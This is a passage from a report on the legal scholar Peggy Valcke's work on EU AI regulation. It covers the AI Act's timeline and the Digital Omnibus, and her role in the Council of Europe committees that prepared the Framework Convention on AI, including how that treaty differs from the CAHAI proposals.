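| February 2025 | First bans; duty on AI literacy, since softened |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
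| December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent |
| December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices |

### The commentary and the primer

Valcke edited *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary* (2024) with Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan and Nikolaus Forgó. It goes through the Act article by article, so lawyers can look up what a provision means and how it relates to other laws. This is useful because few court rulings interpret the Act. Any passage that relies on the Act's original dates is already outdated because of the Omnibus.

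The same three editors produced *AI Governance and Liability in Europe: A Primer* (2025). The law on AI liability was unsettled when the book appeared. The EU had just revised its product liability rules to cover software, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But in 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault in cases involving AI, so many claims will still depend on national law.

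Valcke's editing of the two volumes does not show whether she thinks the AI Act sets its risk tiers correctly, or whether she regrets the withdrawal of the liability proposal.

Her joint work also leaves her views on general-purpose models and catastrophic AI risk unclear. The 2018 article reports other groups' warnings about an AI arms race and self-improving AI, but does not assess how likely either is.

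### Is there too much information law?

Valcke's October 2025 lecture in Amsterdam was titled *The Unbearable Lightness of Being … an Information Lawyer*. The announcement describes two complaints about thirty years of legislation. Some information lawyers wonder whether there is "too much of a good thing", with separate laws on telecoms, media, platforms, data, cybersecurity and AI. Others object that these laws have done little for competitive markets or for the rights of consumers and citizens.

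The two complaints can both be right, but they call for different remedies. If companies struggle with overlapping duties, lawmakers can merge or repeal some of them. If the laws have little effect because nobody enforces them, repeal would not help, and the money might be better spent on regulators. Belgium has the second problem, since it still lacks a complete framework for enforcing the AI Act. IViR says that Valcke discussed common pitfalls, déjà vus and new tensions in the field, but it published no recording or text with the announcement, so her answer to the two complaints is not available there.

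Less than a month after the lecture, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, two legislative proposals that addressed the first complaint. One covers data, privacy and cybersecurity, and the other amends the AI Act. In *Digital Omnibus*, its reply to an advisory committee's opinion, the European Commission (2026) presented them as a way to simplify the rules and reduce administrative burdens while upholding fundamental rights.

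Industry wanted more than a delay. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), in *AI omnibus*, called the delay "a necessary pause" but argued that the debate was missing the core issue of whether simplification would be real. A later start gives companies more time but removes none of their duties. The Good Lobby thought the Omnibus might have made matters more complicated. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 now have to follow a second timetable, and people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly must wait longer for the Act's protection.

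González Fuster lectured on the same subject at IViR eleven months after Valcke (*EU digital law*, 2026). According to the announcement, simplification is more complicated than its initiators imagined and may be "more deeply impactful than ever feared" by its opponents.

The Commission's next step is a "fitness check" of the digital rulebook, due in early 2027. It will focus on the cumulative impact of existing laws, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). That focus suits the first complaint. To answer the second, the Commission would also need to find out what each law has achieved, which is harder to measure than the cost of compliance.

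Valcke's earlier publications give only partial clues to where she stands. The 2018 article she co-signed warned that "heavy-handed or misconceived regulation" could lead society to use AI too little, but also called for a new EU agency. In her own articles of 2011 and 2012, she favoured rules aimed at demonstrated risks but distrusted deregulation in the name of the "empowered" user. These positions would be compatible with removing duplicate rules, but less so with cutting rules before anyone had checked their effects.

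## What part did she play in the Council of Europe's AI treaty and media work?

Valcke has represented Belgium in the Council of Europe's work on an AI treaty since it began in 2019, and in 2021 she co-chaired the group that worked out what a binding treaty might contain. The eventual treaty, the Framework Convention, commits its parties to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is weaker than the 2021 proposals on private companies, national security and banned uses. At the start of December 2026, only the EU had ratified it, and it was not yet in force.

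### Preparing the ground

The Committee of Ministers, through which member governments run the Council of Europe, adopted CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September 2019, according to the Council of Europe (2019). CAHAI first met that November and elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia as its chair. The Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2019) on the first meeting of CAHAI's bureau, a seven-member steering group, lists Valcke as vice-president.

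CAHAI spent 2020 on a feasibility study, then created a Legal Frameworks Group to turn the findings into elements of a legal text. At the group's first meeting, held online in February 2021, three delegates offered to chair it: Valcke, the Italian diplomat Riccardo Villa, and Mia Spolander of Finland. The members elected Valcke and Villa as co-chairs.

According to the Council of Europe's minutes, *Liste des décisions et rapport abrégé* (2021), the group did not yet know what kind of document it was preparing. Some delegations wanted a traditional convention, because the many non-binding texts on AI in particular sectors had proved less effective in practice. The choice belonged to the Committee of Ministers, so the group agreed to write provisions that would suit a binding treaty but that others could adapt into non-binding guidance if the ministers preferred. It left open whether AI called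 for new human rights or only for better protection of existing ones.

Delegations also differed over "red lines", uses of AI that the law would forbid outright. Some thought setting them was a key task for CAHAI, while a few others wanted any such limits to depend on the circumstances and to be necessary and proportionate. Valcke and Villa concluded that the aim was not to block technology or innovation, but that red lines might prove necessary for certain uses that conflict with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the most direct position the minutes attribute to her, but she stated it jointly, as a chair summing up a divided discussion, so it is weak evidence of what she herself would have banned.

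The group then split into seven subgroups, and members could join more than one:

- scope, purpose, definitions, guiding principles and criteria for assessing risk
- responsible handling of data and AI systems, including accountability and oversight
- human freedom, self-determination and profiling
- non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity
- democracy and the rule of law
- legal liability and the roles of states and private actors
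- red lines

In May 2021 the ministers prioritized a legal framework for AI, possibly a binding one covering all sectors. A month later the co-chairs reported on their group's work to the full committee. In *Progress Report*, Valcke and Villa (2021) described the group's task as preparing elements for "a possible future legally binding instrument".

The Council of Europe's permanent staff, the Secretariat, wrote the draft that the group discussed in September, with input from the co-chairs and CAHAI's scientific expert. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), Strojin reminded delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty and that the paper could only be a "grocery list" for whoever did. Delegates still asked the Secretariat to rephrase a reference to new rights so that it meant reinforcing existing rights and filling gaps. Some members did not want bans to cover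 research, so the group worded bans on using AI more firmly than bans on developing it. It postponed the question of civil liability because members disagreed about whether to shift the burden of proof to help consumers.

The minutes mostly attribute such arguments to "some members" or "certain members" without naming countries, so they don't show what Belgium argued for, let alone whether Valcke agreed with it.

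### What CAHAI proposed

CAHAI adopted its final paper at a plenary meeting that ended on 2 December 2021, and the paper was on the Committee of Ministers' agenda the following February. The Legal Frameworks Group had developed the chapters on a binding treaty, and CAHAI's policy group those on additional instruments. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), CAHAI as a whole recommended a binding treaty that would apply to every sector and set stricter requirements for riskier systems. More detailed instruments could follow for particular fields.

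Several of CAHAI's recommendations would have given individuals specific protections. When AI makes or informs a decision affecting their legal rights or other significant interests, people should be able to learn what role it played and challenge the decision before a national authority. They should also know when they are dealing with a machine and be able to choose to deal with a human instead, subject to exceptions set by law. In the public sector, CAHAI wanted a mandatory right to human review unless there was an overriding legitimate reason to exclude it. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving national supervisors enough independence, money and staff.

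CAHAI devised a two-stage procedure for deciding how risky a system is. Every system would get a brief initial review, and only those with clear signs of risk would need a full assessment, called HUDERIA, of their effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor would identify the risks, estimate how likely and how severe they are, establish who is responsible for dealing with them, and then choose remedies and keep checking whether they work. A substantial change to the system would require a new assessment. CAHAI wanted this model to remain non-binding, so the treaty itself would not have prescribed the method.

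It predicted that the assessment would be fairly straightforward for human rights, where international obligations are well defined, and harder for democracy and the rule of law. For those, it suggested treating harm to a related right as a sign of wider harm. For instance, a system that interferes with free elections also damages democracy. This helps when a recognised right is at stake but would be less useful for slow changes in public debate that violate no particular person's rights.

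### What the negotiators changed

At their May 2022 meeting in Turin, the ministers asked for work on a treaty to proceed quickly. CAHAI's successor, CAI, negotiated the text. Its terms of reference, according to the Council of Europe, called for a treaty that focused on general common principles, was "conducive to innovation" and was open to non-member states. EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) lists the participants as the 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Companies, civil society groups and academics took part as observers. Valcke led the Belgian delegation, which in early 2024 also included two officials from economic affairs, according to a Council of Europe participant list (2024).

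The treaty's final text appears in English in the Dutch official publication, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* (2024). The treaty differs from CAHAI's paper on three important points.

| Issue | CAHAI's paper, December 2021 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The treaty applies to public and private actors alike | It applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them; each party chooses how to address the risks from other companies |
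| National security | Defence excluded; national security left for further discussion | Defence excluded; parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security |
| Prohibited uses | The treaty provides for bans and moratoria on uses with unacceptable risks | Each party assesses for itself whether it needs a ban or moratorium |

The first change matters most for everyday uses of AI. Under CAHAI's plan, a bank that used AI to decide on loans would have come under the treaty just as a tax office would. Under the final text, each party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice by the time it ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only three declarations. Norway chose to apply the principles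 and obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, whose rules on credit scoring have yet to start.

The national security exception is wide, but states that use it are still bound by other international law and are expected to respect their human rights obligations and democratic institutions. For Council of Europe members, those obligations include the European Convention on Human Rights, which individuals can enforce in the Strasbourg court. Non-members such as the United States and Japan are not bound by that convention, so for them the exception removes more of the protection the AI treaty might have added.

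CAHAI had already been cautious about prohibiting uses of AI. It would have allowed a ban only where the risk was objectively unacceptable and no other feasible measure would work as well, and it wanted a way to lift bans later. In September 2021 the Legal Frameworks Group agreed not to give examples, but the December paper named two areas for particular attention: biometric systems, especially those that lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that determines access to essential services. The final treaty has no such list. A government complies with the provision even if it considers whether a ban is needed and decides that it is not. This matters less in the EU, because the AI Act contains its own bans.

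The negotiators also settled whether to create new rights, a question the group had left open in February 2021. CAHAI had leaned towards combining some direct rights for individuals with duties for states, but the final treaty instead places duties on the parties. A speech in the Council of Europe's *AI Policy Summit 2024* (2024) confirmed that the treaty creates no new human rights specific to AI. The speech also presented the treaty's principles as applying to both public and private systems, which is only loosely true because each party can choose how to deal with private companies.

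The ministers' instructions partly explain these changes, since they favoured general principles over detailed rules and asked for a treaty that countries outside Europe could join. The EU, however, strongly supported covering public and private actors alike, in a way compatible with the coming AI Act, according to *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The compromise suggests that other governments would not accept this. As an EU member, Belgium would have had little room to take a very different position, so the outcome reveals even less about Valcke's own preferences.

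### Media and public debate

The Council of Europe also advises its members on media policy, often with the help of expert committees. Valcke's profile at the International Institute of Communications lists only two Council of Europe posts, both on the AI committees CAHAI and CAI. But those committees did discuss some of the problems she studies as a media lawyer.

In September 2021 the Legal Frameworks Group called AI's influence on public opinion crucial and worried about the growing power of a few internet companies. The Secretariat warned that it had used general language because there was no well-established set of principles on democracy. In the December paper, CAHAI recommended that a binding treaty should address how AI shapes public opinion and whether it discourages people from speaking freely. It also called for attention to online platforms, because concentrated economic power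 and data could undermine democratic processes. It left microtargeting, profiling and deepfakes in elections to possible later instruments for particular sectors.

Some of this survived in the Framework Convention, which obliges parties to take measures that seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Its transparency provision also covers identifying AI-generated content. These duties are broad enough to support rules on how platforms rank the news, but they do not require any particular rule. A country could instead rely on media education or on laws it already has. The treaty therefore gives governments a reason to look at exposure diversity but does not specify how much is enough. Valcke had described this difficulty ten years before the negotiations began in earnest.

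### Was a wider treaty worth the concessions?

CAHAI argued that the treaty should be open to countries outside Europe because AI companies and researchers work across borders, so common standards would have more effect and create fairer competition. There was precedent in the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime, which had 66 parties at the time, and data protection, which had 55. Many of those parties were not members of the organisation. A stricter treaty that only European countries joined would have added less inside the EU, where the AI Act was already in preparation.

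Critics thought the text had given up too much. In March 2024, when CAI finished its work, Agence Europe reported that the authority overseeing the EU institutions' use of personal data was disappointed with it (*European Data Protection Supervisor disappointed with Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*). Civil society groups also objected to the national security exemption. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, saw strengths in the treaty's flexible, technology-neutral principles but expected the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effectiveness.

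The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, was more welcoming. It had earlier called for a comprehensive treaty, possibly open to non-members, that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, address everyone involved and include ways to ensure that states carried it out. In its opinion on the draft, the Assembly recalled these demands and "warmly" welcomed the finished text. The treaty does well on openness, but it does not address private companies on equal terms with others.

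So far the concessions have brought signatures from five of the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No country outside Europe has ratified the treaty, so it does not yet bind any of the five, and it is too early to say that openness has spread the standards beyond Europe.

### Where the treaty stands

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Twenty states and the EU have signed it, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

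The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, with the European Parliament's consent, at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Neither Belgium nor any other EU country has signed in its own name, but the EU's ratification extends the treaty to their territory in matters within the EU's powers. So although Belgium sent a delegation to every stage of the work, it will take part mainly through the EU.

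Five signatories must ratify the treaty before it enters into force, and Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that at least three must be Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member, so four more ratifications are needed. If EU countries continue to leave the matter to the EU, at least three of those must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside it, 15 of which have signed. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. Even if that ratification came in December 2026, the treaty could not apply before April 2027.

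Valcke remains involved in the Council of Europe's work on technology. Its new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies held its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg in April 2026. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) includes her for Belgium, alongside Alexander Hoefmans of the economy ministry. The committee's chair, Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain, and its vice-chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, both worked with her in the Legal Frameworks Group in 2021.
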